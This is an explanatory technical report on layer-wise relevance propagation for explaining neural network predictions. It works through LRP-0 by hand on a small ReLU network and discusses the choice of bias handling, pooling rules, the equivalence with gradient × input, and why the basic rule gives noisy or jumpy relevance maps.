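# How layer-wise relevance propagation shares relevance among neurons, and how the choice of rule changes the result

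## What LRP computes and which values it reads from the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a neural network. It takes the score the network gave to one answer, such as "cat" for a particular photograph, and divides it backward through the layers until every input feature has a share, called its relevance. Features can be pixels in an image classifier, tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model, or air temperatures in a weather model. Relevance is positive if the feature counted towards the score and negative if it counted against it. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for images, and most of LRP's vocabulary still comes from that paper.

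With images, people usually view the result as a saliency map, or heatmap, in which the colour of each pixel shows the score an explanation method gave it. Red commonly marks positive scores and blue marks negative ones. Other explanation methods also produce saliency maps, so the term doesn't imply a particular way of computing the scores.

LRP works on a trained network and leaves it unchanged. It needs the network's weights and the value of every neuron for the input in question. It takes little computation, roughly as much as one backward pass through the network, according to Samek, Arras and colleagues in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. The drawback is that someone has to design a backward step that suits each type of layer.

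### The values inside a network

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers of neurons, and each neuron holds one number. In the first layer, these numbers are the input. Every later neuron computes its number from those in the layer below, using one weight per connection and one bias, which is a constant it adds. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed.

Take a neuron j and one of the lower neurons that feed it, i. Write a_i for the value of the lower neuron, w_ij for the weight between the two and b_j for the bias. The rest of the subject rests on three quantities:

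- The contribution of i to j is z_ij = a_i w_ij.
- The pre-activation of j is the sum of all its contributions plus the bias, z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j.
- The post-activation of j is a_j = g(z_j), where g is the activation function. This is the value that j sends on.

The most important activation function here is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), g(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces all others with zero. A ReLU neuron is inactive when its pre-activation is zero or negative, and its post-activation is then zero.

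Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of 1 and receives the values 2 and 1 from two lower neurons through weights of 3 and −4. The contributions are 6 and −4, so the pre-activation is 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. If the bias is −3 instead, the contributions stay the same, but the pre-activation is −1 and the neuron is inactive.

Image networks mostly use convolutional layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, so the same weights respond to a pattern wherever it occurs. A layer applies many such grids, and the values each grid produces form a channel. The red, green and blue planes of a colour photograph are also channels. Every value in a channel is still a neuron with its own contributions, pre-activation and post-activation, so the same definitions apply.

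A classifier outputs one number per class, the logit, which can be positive or negative. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. LRP normally starts from the logit and leaves out the softmax, because a probability mixes the evidence about one class with the evidence about all the other classes. For example, the probability of "cat" also rises when the logit for "dog" falls. Bach and colleagues started from the logit for handwritten digits, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* does the same for classifiers of walking patterns.

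### Two meanings of "pre-activation"

Research papers differ on whether "pre-activation" means z_j, the sum, or z_ij, the single product. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, define it as the weighted sum that enters a neuron before the activation function, and call the single product a contribution. This report uses both terms the same way. Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021), in *ECQx*, describe z_j as the aggregation of "the pre-activations z_ij", and *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* also uses the word for a single connection. Bach and colleagues use it for both, calling them "local and global pre-activations".

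This is more than a quibble for someone writing code. One of the 2015 rules treats "negative and positive pre-activations separately". It means the contributions: within a single neuron, put the 6 on one side and the −4 on the other. A programmer who took the word to mean z_j would instead sort whole neurons into active and inactive ones, which is a different computation and gives a different map. The safe habit is to ignore the word and look at the subscripts. Two letters mean a connection, one letter means a neuron. (The letters themselves vary. Higgs and colleagues write z_jk for what is z_ij here, and Bach and colleagues often write x_i for a_i.)

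### How the score is made up, and how it would change

LRP breaks down the score a network actually gave into contributions from the input features. The older way to explain a prediction is to take a gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to each input feature, which measures how the score would change if that feature changed a little.

A feature's gradient and its contribution can differ even in a model with no hidden layers. If the neuron above, without its ReLU, is the entire model, the score is 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1. The gradient for the first feature is 3 for every input, but the feature's contribution is 6 when x₁ = 2 and 0 when x₁ = 0. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) explains that a feature should count as relevant when it is present in the image and the classifier reacts to it. The gradient measures only the classifier's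 reaction. Gradients also need not sum to the score. Here they sum to 3 − 4 = −1, while the score is 3. Bach and colleagues make the general point that the derivative at a point has no direct relationship to the value of the function there.

Higgs and colleagues compared explanations from the gradient family with those from the family that contains LRP. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a standard example of chaos, and computed explanations at 500 states of the system. The signed scores from the two families were close to uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised the correlation to at most 0.35. A network with three inputs is much simpler than an image classifier, but the result shows that neither family approximates the other. The gradient suits a forecaster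 who wants to know which measurement error would change the forecast most, but not one who wants to know which variables the network used.

Neither method settles whether a feature has a causal effect. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that split one prediction among its features, warn against reading such splits as causal effects. Doing so requires assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and data even more rarely satisfy. If a diagnostic network gives high relevance to a symptom, the symptom contributed to the score, but this doesn't show whether treating it would help the patient.

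### The problem of 2015 and the conservation constraint

Bach and colleagues wanted experts to be able to check an image classifier's decision by seeing which parts of the image led to it. This is difficult because many non-linear steps separate the pixels from the score. Given an image x and a classifier whose score f(x) is positive when the object is present, they sought a number R_d for every pixel d such that the numbers add up, at least approximately, to f(x). Positive numbers represent evidence for the object's presence, and negative numbers represent evidence against it. They measured this evidence relative to a score of zero, where the classifier is most uncertain.

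They did this for two kinds of classifier that were winning competitions at the time, multilayer neural networks and Bag of Words models. A Bag of Words model compares many small patches of an image with a vocabulary of typical patches, summarises the result in one vector, and passes the vector to a kernel classifier such as a support vector machine. They tested LRP on artificial pictures of polygons and circles, handwritten digits, and photographs from the PASCAL VOC 2009 competition. They also applied it to a ready-made network for 1,000 categories of object, because they wanted to show that LRP needs no special tricks during training.

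What ties such different classifiers together is that each computes its score in stages. Bach and colleagues required the relevance to keep the same total at every stage:

f(x) = … = Σ_j R_j (upper layer) = Σ_i R_i (layer below) = … = Σ_d R_d (input)

LRP conserves relevance, so each neuron passes all the relevance it receives to the neurons below it. Becking and colleagues compare this conservation with Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits.

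A bias also contributes to the score, so the features' shares alone may not add up to it. In the one-neuron model, the score of 3 consists of 6 from the first feature, −4 from the second and 1 from the bias, so the features add up to only 2. One can leave the remaining 1 with the bias, in which case conservation holds only if the bias share is counted. Or one can spread it evenly over the features, as Bach and colleagues do in one of their examples, which here gives 6.5 and −3.5, a total of 3. Anyone who compares the sum of a map's pixels with the logit should know which method the software used.

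Conservation also allows many ways to divide the score, and Bach and colleagues give an example of a misleading one, which divides it in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. In the one-neuron model, the first feature then gets 3 × 6/10 = 1.8 and the second gets 3 × 4/10 = 1.2. These sum to 3, so conservation holds, but the second feature now appears as evidence in favour even though it lowered the score by 4. A map can therefore satisfy conservation and still be wrong about the direction of every negative influence.

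The 2015 definition is therefore a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. A propagation rule completes it by specifying how to split a neuron's relevance among the neurons feeding it. The basic rule, LRP-0, splits relevance in proportion to their signed contributions.

To apply such a rule at neuron j, a program needs the contributions z_ij, the pre-activation z_j and the relevance R_j that j has received from the layer above. Bach and colleagues point out that once R_j is fixed, the choice of activation function g does not affect how it is split. However, g does affect R_j itself, because it determines the post-activation a_j, which determines how much j contributed to the layer above and hence how much relevance it receives. The earlier neuron with the bias of −3 has contributions of 6 and −4 but outputs zero, so LRP-0 gives it no relevance to pass down.

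Zero values have the same effect at the input, so the way data is prepared matters. In one set of digit experiments, Bach and colleagues coded black pixels as 1 and white pixels as −1 so that blank paper could also carry evidence. If white had been 0, white pixels would have contributed nothing. With their coding, the open gap at the top of a handwritten 4 received strongly positive relevance for the class "4". When they explained the score for "9" on the same image, the gap counted as evidence against that class, since a 9 would have a stroke there. A pixel's relevance depends on which class score is being explained, so a relevance map is incomplete unless it names the class.

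### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work on LRP has moved from images to language models. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, used LRP to find which internal components of a model produce a given behaviour. Activation patching tests this directly by replacing a component's value with its value from another prompt and observing the change in output. This is slow in a large model, so the usual shortcut estimates the effect from gradients. *RelP* replaces those gradients with LRP coefficients. For the fully connected blocks of GPT-2 Large, on 100 pairs of prompts testing whether the model picks the right indirect object, its estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the activation patching results, compared with 0.006 for the gradient estimates. This is the paper's headline result and comes from one task. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation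 at Inference Time* (2026) uses relevance scores for individual tokens to reduce invented content while a model that handles both images and text is running.

In image work, *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) starts the backward pass from a detection score or a segmentation logit instead of a class score, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) deals with networks that reach the right answer from the wrong feature. In Earth science, the review by Higgs and colleagues includes a 2025 study that used LRP on forecasts of Arctic sea-ice motion and found that the network relied on wind, which makes physical sense.

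Users have also become more careful about the rule. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports choosing rules for each architecture by faithfulness, meaning how well the relevance scores predict the change in the output when the marked features are removed. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends that anyone who publishes an LRP map of a tissue image also state the propagation rules and their parameters.

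## Running the basic procedure on a small network

LRP-0 is easiest to follow on a network small enough to work through by hand. The example network has two inputs, three hidden ReLU neurons, one output neuron without a ReLU, and no biases. The inputs are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.

The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass, during which the program stores the value of every neuron:

| Neuron | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ | Pre-activation | Post-activation | Contribution to the output |
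|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 1 × (−5) = −5 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| h2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| h3 | 2 × (−2) = −4 | 1 × 1 = 1 | −3 | 0 | 0 × 3 = 0 |

The output is 2 + 4 + 0 = 6, and this is the score to explain.

### Choosing the output and its starting relevance

The output neuron's starting relevance is its own value, 6. In a classifier, the chosen class starts with its logit as its relevance, and all other classes start with zero. *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016), a step-by-step guide to programming LRP, does this for a photograph of a castle, using VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 1,000 classes. The network gives "castle" a score of 11.029 and "church" a score of 9.522, and the program sets every score except the one for "castle" to zero before the backward pass.

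The chosen class doesn't have to be the one with the highest score. If the network got the answer wrong, Samek and colleagues suggest it may be useful to start from the correct class, which shows the features that counted in that class's favour.

The starting value only sets the scale of the results. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, which describes an LRP package for the Julia programming language, uses 1 as the starting value instead of the score. On the small network, this would divide every result by 6, and the relevance of the inputs would add up to 1. This doesn't matter for a single image, but it makes a confident prediction and an uncertain one look equally strong.

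A starting value of zero produces an empty map. This can happen by accident in the handwritten-digit network in Montavon's tutorial, where an extra ReLU on the outputs turns every negative class score into 0.0. The ReLU makes no difference for the winning class, but someone who wants to know why the network rejected "4" for a picture of a 2 needs to remove it first, because a score of 0.0 leaves no relevance to propagate.

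### Passing the relevance down

LRP-0 computes the relevance of each lower neuron i from the neurons j that it feeds:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) R_j

Neuron i contributes the fraction z_ij / z_j of neuron j's pre-activation and receives the same fraction of j's relevance. In *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019) write the rule in this form and call it LRP-z, a name also used in software.

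Bach and colleagues call each term of the sum a message, which travels along a connection in the opposite direction to the forward pass. To guarantee that relevance is conserved, they require a neuron's relevance to equal both the sum of the messages that reach it from above and the sum of the messages it sends down.

The small network has nine connections and therefore nine messages:

| From | To | Fraction z_ij / z_j | Relevance of the upper neuron | Message |
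|---|---|---|---|---|
| output | h1 | 2/6 | 6 | 2 |
| output | h2 | 4/6 | 6 | 4 |
| output | h3 | 0/6 | 6 | 0 |
| h1 | x₁ | 6/1 | 2 | 12 |
| h1 | x₂ | −5/1 | 2 | −10 |
| h2 | x₁ | 2/4 | 4 | 2 |
| h2 | x₂ | 2/4 | 4 | 2 |
| h3 | x₁ | −4/−3 | 0 | 0 |
| h3 | x₂ | 1/−3 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden neurons therefore have relevance (2, 4, 0). Adding up the messages that reach each input gives x₁ a relevance of 12 + 2 + 0 = 14 and x₂ a relevance of −10 + 2 + 0 = −8.

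x₁ has a relevance of 14, even though the whole score is only 6. Most of that relevance comes through h1. Because the contributions of 6 and −5 almost cancel there, h1 sends messages of 12 and −10 despite having a relevance of only 2. The fractions at a neuron have to add up to 1, but individual fractions can be negative or greater than 1.

The signs follow from the same fractions. Bach and colleagues point out that a message has the opposite sign to the upper neuron's relevance whenever the contribution opposes the neuron's total, as the −5 does at h1. If h1's output weight were −2 instead of 2, h1 would count against the score and both messages would change sign. Its relevance would be −2, and it would send −12 to x₁ and +10 to x₂. The relevance of x₂ would be positive because x₂ would be reducing the activation of a neuron that lowers the score.

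The final scores are net amounts. The −8 for x₂ combines −10 through h1 with +2 through h2, and a map of the inputs doesn't show that these contributions have opposite signs. Image software usually combines scores once more. A colour pixel has three inputs, for red, green and blue, and Montavon adds their relevance to get one number per pixel.

The last step is to check that relevance has the same total in every layer. The output has 6, the hidden layer has 2 + 4 + 0 = 6 and the inputs have 14 − 8 = 6. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to text classifiers, states this condition for each layer separately, and it is useful to test it that way in code. If the totals agree down to one layer but differ at the next, the mistake is in the step between those two layers.

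### Why h3 receives nothing

h3 has the largest weight to the output, 3, but its post-activation is 0. Its contribution to the output is therefore 0 × 3 = 0, and its share of the relevance is 0/6. Since it has no relevance, its own messages are zero too, whatever its fractions are. Samek and colleagues reach the same result by treating a neuron's relevance as its post-activation times a constant, which leaves an inactive neuron with nothing to redistribute.

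This is reasonable because h3 added nothing to the score. But h3 is inactive because x₁ contributes −4 to it. If x₁ fell below 0.5 while x₂ stayed at 1, h3 would become active and raise the score. The relevance of 14 assigned to x₁ does not reflect this suppressing effect.

### When a pre-activation is close to zero

The rule divides by the pre-activation z_j, so it is undefined when z_j is zero. Bach and colleagues note that their formula needs an adjustment for this case, and most programs add a small number to the denominator. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) call division by small values the main drawback of current LRP methods.

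In a ReLU network, a small pre-activation does not by itself make LRP-0 messages large. If the weight from x₂ to h1 were −5.9 instead of −5, the pre-activation of h1 would drop from 1 to 0.1 and the fraction for x₁ would rise from 6 to 60. But h1 would also contribute only 0.2 to the output, so its relevance would be 0.2, and the message to x₁ would still be 60 × 0.2 = 12. The large fraction and the small relevance offset each other because the relevance of h1 is proportional to its value, as is always the case under LRP-0. If another method assigned the relevance in the layers above, this proportionality may no longer hold, and dividing by a tiny pre-activation can then produce a huge message.

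### Biases

The choice between leaving a bias its share and spreading that share over the inputs comes up again at every neuron that has a bias. Suppose h3 had a bias of 4. Its pre-activation would be −4 + 1 + 4 = 1, so it would be active, contribute 1 × 3 = 3 to the output and raise the score to 9. LRP-0 would give it a relevance of 3. There are at least three ways to divide that 3:

| Treatment of the bias | Message h3 to x₁ | Message h3 to x₂ | Share left with the bias | Final relevance of x₁ | Final relevance of x₂ |
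|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it in the denominator and let it keep its share | −12 | 3 | 12 | 2 | −5 |
| Count it in the denominator, then spread its share evenly | −6 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Leave it out of the denominator | 4 | −1 | 0 | 18 | −9 |

Every row adds up to 9, so we can't distinguish the rows by their sums. But x₂ counts against the score in two rows and in favour of it in the third.

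Leaving the bias out of the denominator wrongly gives x₁ a positive message from h3, although x₁ pushed h3 down by 4. The signs are reversed because the contributions alone add up to −3, while the neuron's pre-activation is 1. A programmer could easily make this mistake by copying the message formula in Bach and colleagues into a network with biases. That formula has only the contributions in its denominator, which is correct for their example because it has no biases. Samek and colleagues, Montavon, and Julia-XAI all include the bias in the denominator.

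The remaining options are to keep the bias's share separate or to spread it. Spreading it gives every input of the neuron an equal part, even inputs whose value was zero, so blank pixels in an image receive relevance. Keeping it separate is the better default, as long as whoever reports the map also reports how much relevance went to biases. That share is one reason Samek and colleagues write conservation as an approximate equality. Kohlbrenner and colleagues, by contrast, write that the rule in general keeps every layer's total equal to the score.

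### Pooling and batch normalization

Image networks contain layers other than convolutions and ReLUs, such as pooling layers, and these need a backward step too. A pooling layer shrinks a grid of values by replacing each small block, often 2 × 2, with one number. Average-pooling uses the block's mean, and max-pooling uses its largest value.

Average-pooling needs no new rule because, as Samek and colleagues observe, it is a linear layer whose weights are positive constants. If a block has the values 1, 4, 0 and 3, their mean is 2, and they contribute 0.25, 1, 0 and 0.75 to it. If the pooled neuron has a relevance of 8, LRP-0 therefore gives the four inputs relevances of 1, 4, 0 and 3.

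For max-pooling, Samek and colleagues describe a winner-take-all scheme, in which the neuron with the value 4 gets the entire relevance of 8. Montavon's code instead treats max-pooling as average-pooling during the backward pass, which again gives 1, 4, 0 and 3. Both versions conserve relevance. Winner-take-all is closer to what the network computed, since the neuron with the value 3 had no effect on the result. Averaging spreads the relevance over the whole block, so the result partly describes a slightly different network.

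The forward pass still has to use the original max-pooling, or the program will explain a score that the real network didn't produce. Montavon's code does this correctly for a single image, but it replaces the max-pooling layers in the same list the forward pass uses. Anyone who adapts the code for a second image has to put them back first.

Batch normalization rescales each channel's values during training to keep their mean and spread stable. After training, it uses constants to turn a pre-activation z into g(z − m)/d + t, where m and d are a stored mean and standard deviation, and g and t are learned values. This step is linear, so one can merge it into the neighbouring linear layer. If the normalization comes directly after that layer, merging multiplies the layer's weights by g/d and replaces its bias b with g(b − m)/d + t. Samek and colleagues do this after training and before LRP,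 which leaves only linear layers, ReLUs and pooling.

Suppose the network normalized h2 with m = 2, d = 1, g = 2 and t = 0. Its pre-activation would stay at 4, since 2 × (4 − 2) = 4. Merging the normalization into h2 changes its weights from (1, 2) to (2, 4) and gives it a bias of −4. The two inputs now contribute 4 each, and the bias brings the total to 4. The relevance of 4 therefore splits into messages of 4 and 4, with −4 left for the bias.

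LRP-0 would give the same messages if the program treated normalization as a separate linear layer, as Julia-XAI classifies it. The normalization layer would pass 8 to the original sum and −4 to its bias, and the 8 would then split into 4 and 4. The two approaches can give different results if a rule treats positive and negative contributions differently, so a description of the method should say whether the layers were merged.

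### The procedure in code

A program can handle a whole layer at once instead of computing messages one by one. Montavon and Julia-XAI both do this by splitting the rule into four operations. In the pseudocode below, a dot stands for matrix multiplication, while * and / work element by element. The matrix W[l] holds the weights w_ij into layer l, with one row per lower neuron.

```
# run the network and store the values
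a[0] = x
for l = 1 to L:
    a[l] = activation(a[l-1] · W[l] + b[l])

# keep only the chosen output
R[L] = a[L] * mask

# pass the relevance down
for l = L down to 1:
    z = a[l-1] · W[l] + b[l]        # 1. forward
    s = R[l] / z                    # 2. divide
    c = s · transpose(W[l])         # 3. backward
    R[l-1] = a[l-1] * c             # 4. multiply
```

For the lower layer of the small network, the steps work as follows:

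1. The forward step recomputes the pre-activations without applying the ReLU, which gives z = (1, 4, −3).
2. The division gives s = (2/1, 4/4, 0/−3) = (2, 1, 0), the relevance that each hidden neuron has per unit of pre-activation.
3. The backward step sends these numbers down through the weights. For x₁ it gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 − 2 × 0 = 7, and for x₂ it gives −5 × 2 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = −8. This is the relevance that each input earns per unit of its own value.
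4. Multiplying by the inputs gives (2 × 7, 1 × (−8)) = (14, −8), as before.

The code leaves out the small number in the denominator, which a real program needs even when a neuron has no relevance to pass down. If a neuron has no bias and all its inputs are zero, then z = 0 and R = 0, so the program computes 0/0, and the undefined result would spread to every neuron below it. Montavon adds 0.000000001 to z to prevent this.

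The code also doesn't store the relevance that goes to biases, so the totals leave it out. Adding up b_j × s_j over the neurons of each layer gives the missing amount and completes the sum check. For h3, which has a bias of 4, s is 3/1 = 3, so the bias share is 4 × 3 = 12, as in the table above.

Convolutional layers use the same four steps, but writing out their weights as one matrix is impractical because, according to Julia-XAI's documentation, it would be very large and mostly zeros. Step 3, however, is the operation that machine-learning libraries already use to compute gradients. In PyTorch, a widely used library, one multiplies z by s, adds up the products and computes the gradient with respect to a[l−1]. The library must treat s as a constant. Otherwise it differentiates z × (R/z), which is just R and doesn't depend on a[l−1], so the gradient is zero and the map is blank.

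If the software lists ReLUs as separate layers, relevance passes through them unchanged, because the division in step 2 already uses the pre-activation. For layers that only rearrange values, the relevance is rearranged in reverse.

Libraries differ in how much of this they automate. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, attach LRP rules to individual operations such as addition and matrix multiplication instead of to whole layers, so that a new architecture needs no code of its own. They wrote rules for 47 operations, which covered 99.92% of the 31,465 steps in 15 architectures. That figure only counts steps for which a rule existed, and the choice of rule still matters. They suggest splitting relevance between the two parts of a sum in proportion to their absolute sizes. Applied to the 6 and −5 at h1, this would divide the relevance of 2 into about 1.09 and 0.91.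 This keeps the numbers small but loses the negative influence of x₂, which is why Bach and colleagues had objected to dividing by absolute size.

They also found a practical problem with storing values. An addition has a derivative of 1 with respect to both of its parts, so PyTorch can compute the gradient without storing them, but LRP needs them to work out the shares of relevance. Their program postpones the step, continues down the network until it finds stored values from which it can rebuild the missing ones, and then completes the calculation.

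LRP-0 also has a much shorter implementation. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, part of the documentation for an LRP library for transformers, describes a backward pass that multiplies by the input only once, at the end. This works on a ReLU network because step 4 multiplies each active neuron's number by its post-activation, and step 2 in the layer below divides by its pre-activation, which is the same value. In the small network, step 3 at the output gives the hidden neurons (2, 1, 3). Multiplying by (1, 4, 0) and dividing by (1, 4, −3) gives (2, 1, 0), so together the two steps only set the inactive neuron's number to zero.

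## Why the basic rule gives noisy maps

On photographs, LRP-0 tends to produce speckled maps in which positive and negative pixels lie side by side. Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, computed such maps for 200 photographs with VGG-16. On average, half of the relevance in a map was negative, and the pixels largely cancelled one another, leaving 92% of the score in the biases. Writing LRP-0 in terms of the gradient makes the causes easier to see.

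### LRP-0 as gradient × input

Gradient × input is an explanation method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. If all hidden neurons are ReLUs and the denominators include the biases, LRP-0 gives exactly the same scores.

The proof works backward from the output. Write f for the output and d_j for the derivative of f with respect to a_j. The claim is that the relevance of every neuron is

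R_j = a_j d_j

This holds at the output, whose relevance is its own value and whose derivative with respect to itself is 1. Suppose it holds for all the neurons j in one layer. LRP-0 then gives a neuron i in the layer below

R_i = Σ_j (a_i w_ij / z_j) a_j d_j = a_i Σ_j w_ij (a_j / z_j) d_j

The ratio a_j / z_j is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. The derivative of the ReLU takes the same two values, so the sum on the right equals d_i by the chain rule. Therefore R_i = a_i d_i, and the same argument applies to each earlier layer down to the inputs.

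In the small network, h1 and h2 are active. The derivative of the output is 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7 with respect to x₁ and 2 × (−5) + 1 × 2 = −8 with respect to x₂. Multiplying these derivatives by the inputs, 2 and 1, gives 14 and −8, the same result as the nine messages.

How the basic rule treats biases affects whether it matches gradient × input. When h3 has a bias of 4, the derivatives are 1 and −5, so gradient × input gives 2 and −5. Of the three ways to treat that bias, only counting it in the denominator and letting it keep its share of the relevance gives the same values.

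Two groups published proofs in 2016. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues) showed that the denominators of the intermediate layers cancel when they include the biases. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans, Müller and colleagues) gave an inductive proof that also covers max-pooling and treats each bias as an extra input with the value 1. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) rewrote the variant of LRP with a small number ε in the denominator as backpropagation with a modified gradient. Gibaru and Nyiri's proof also covers networks whose connections skip layers.

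Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, state the equivalence up to a scaling factor, which allows for programs that start from a relevance other than the score. They also extend it to the original LRP rules in general, which is too broad because the 2015 rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately gives different maps. Later papers state the result more narrowly. For example, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) limits it to the simple rule in networks with only ReLU activations.

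The equivalence also gives gradient × input a justification it had lacked. Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022) remark in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* that proponents of gradient × input presented it as an improvement on the plain gradient without strong arguments. On a ReLU network, gradient × input divides the score exactly among the inputs and biases, which the plain gradient doesn't do.

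### Large contributions that cancel

The formula R_j = a_j d_j explains how h1 can send messages of 12 and −10 when its own relevance is only 2. For an active neuron, R_j / z_j is just d_j, so the message from j to i is z_ij d_j. LRP-0 therefore passes each contribution down at full size, even when the contributions mostly cancel in z_j. In the small network, the absolute relevances sum to 6 in the hidden layer and 22 at the inputs. In a deep network, this sum can grow at every layer.

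Kindermans and colleagues explain why a trained network would contain such cancellations. They treat the input as a mixture of a signal, which the neuron should detect, and distractors, which vary for unrelated reasons. To detect the signal reliably, the neuron needs weights that cancel the distractors.

For example, an edge-detecting neuron might have weights of 1 and −1 on two neighbouring pixels, so that it responds to the difference between them. For pixel values of 6 and 5, its value is 1 and its contributions are 6 and −5. If both pixels become brighter by 45, the contributions change to 51 and −50, but the neuron's value is still 1. The two relevance scores now mostly reflect the pixels' overall brightness, which doesn't affect the neuron's value.

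According to Kindermans and colleagues, using LRP-0 therefore amounts to assuming that the data contain no noise and that every direction in the input is informative. They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 200 ReLUs. They added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.8 to pixel values between 0 and 1. The LRP-0 maps were crisp without noise and got worse as the noise increased. The plain gradient maps had a noisy background even without added noise, but changed little as it increased.

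Part of that initial crispness came from the data, because LRP-0 gives no relevance to background pixels with a value of zero. The evidence is also preliminary, since it comes from one small network and the researchers judged the maps by eye. Still, it suggests that clean results on digits are a poor guide to results on photographs, where few pixels are exactly zero. Kindermans and colleagues consider LRP-0 reliable in higher layers, citing earlier work that found less noise there, but advise caution near the input.

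### Jumps where a neuron switches off

Another problem appears when x₂ rises while x₁ stays at 2. The pre-activation of h1 is 6 − 5x₂, so h1 switches off at x₂ = 1.2. The table shows how the map changes as x₂ passes that point, under both the basic rule and the z+ rule, which splits a neuron's relevance among its positive contributions only. Each pair gives the relevance of x₁ and x₂.

| x₂ | Value of h1 | Output | LRP-0 map | z+ map |
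|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 5.2 | (14, −8.8) | (3, 2.2) |
| 1.19 | 0.05 | 4.48 | (14, −9.52) | (2.1, 2.38) |
| 1.21 | 0 | 4.42 | (2, 2.42) | (2, 2.42) |

At the threshold, the LRP-0 map jumps from (14, −9.6) to (2, 2.4), while the output passes smoothly through 4.4. The second input changes from evidence against the score to evidence for it, although the network's behaviour has hardly changed.

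The relevance of x₁ drops by 12 and that of x₂ rises by 12. These amounts are 2, the output weight of h1, times the contributions that cancel there, 6 and −6. Gibaru and Nyiri prove a general version of this result for a single ReLU crossing its threshold. The size of the jump depends on the contributions that cancel at the neuron, so a smaller change in the input doesn't make the jump smaller. The changes in relevance also sum to zero across the inputs and biases, so checking the total relevance won't reveal the jump.

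A large image network has so many ReLUs that some are likely to be close to their thresholds for any given photograph, so two nearly identical images can get visibly different maps. Gibaru and Nyiri found that a tiny perturbation on VGG-16 changed LRP-0 maps more than ten times as much as it changed maps from the other rules they measured.

The z+ map has no jump at x₂ = 1.2. Since x₁ makes the only positive contribution to h1, it gets all of h1's relevance, and that relevance shrinks to zero as h1 approaches its threshold. But a z+ map can still jump at a max-pooling layer if the program gives all the relevance to the largest value. For example, if the output is the larger of two inputs, the map is (1, 0) for inputs (1, 0.99) but (0, 1.01) for inputs (1, 1.01).

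### The small-denominator explanation

In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) argue that small denominators cause the noise by amplifying the contributions of unimportant pixels, both positive and negative.

This can't be the cause if a program uses LRP-0 in every layer of a ReLU network and counts the biases. The small denominator and the small relevance then offset each other, as they did when h1 had a pre-activation of 0.1. Dividing by a very small number can still cause rounding errors, but Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that computing gradient × input directly avoids the division and gives the exact result.

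Leaving the bias out of the denominator upsets this balance. Suppose a neuron has contributions of 6 and −5.9, a bias of 2 and an output weight of 2. Its pre-activation is 2.1 and its relevance is 4.2.

| Denominator | First message | Second message | Share left with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the bias, 2.1 | 12 | −11.8 | 4 |
| Without the bias, 0.1 | 252 | −247.8 | 0 |

Both rows add up to 4.2, but the messages in the second row are 21 times as large. This neuron is well above its threshold, and the denominator is small only because the program omits the bias.

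The LRP-0 formula in Nyiri and Gibaru has no bias in its denominator, although the networks they define have biases. Their explanation is therefore correct for the formula as they print it, but it doesn't apply to LRP-0 when the denominator includes the biases.

Their evidence consists of pictures. They trained a network with three fully connected layers on digits placed on uneven grey backgrounds, and it reached 91% validation accuracy. The pixels that LRP-0 ranked highest did not pick out the digit well, and the results on two photographs with VGG-16 were also disappointing. These pictures show that the maps were poor but don't isolate the cause. The grey backgrounds alone would make LRP-0 maps messier, because background pixels that used to be zero can now receive relevance. A direct test would compare the same maps with gradient × input. Any difference would come from how the program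 handled the biases or from numerical errors.

The same two researchers give a different account in their 2026 paper, in which messages stay finite as a neuron approaches its threshold and only the jump remains.

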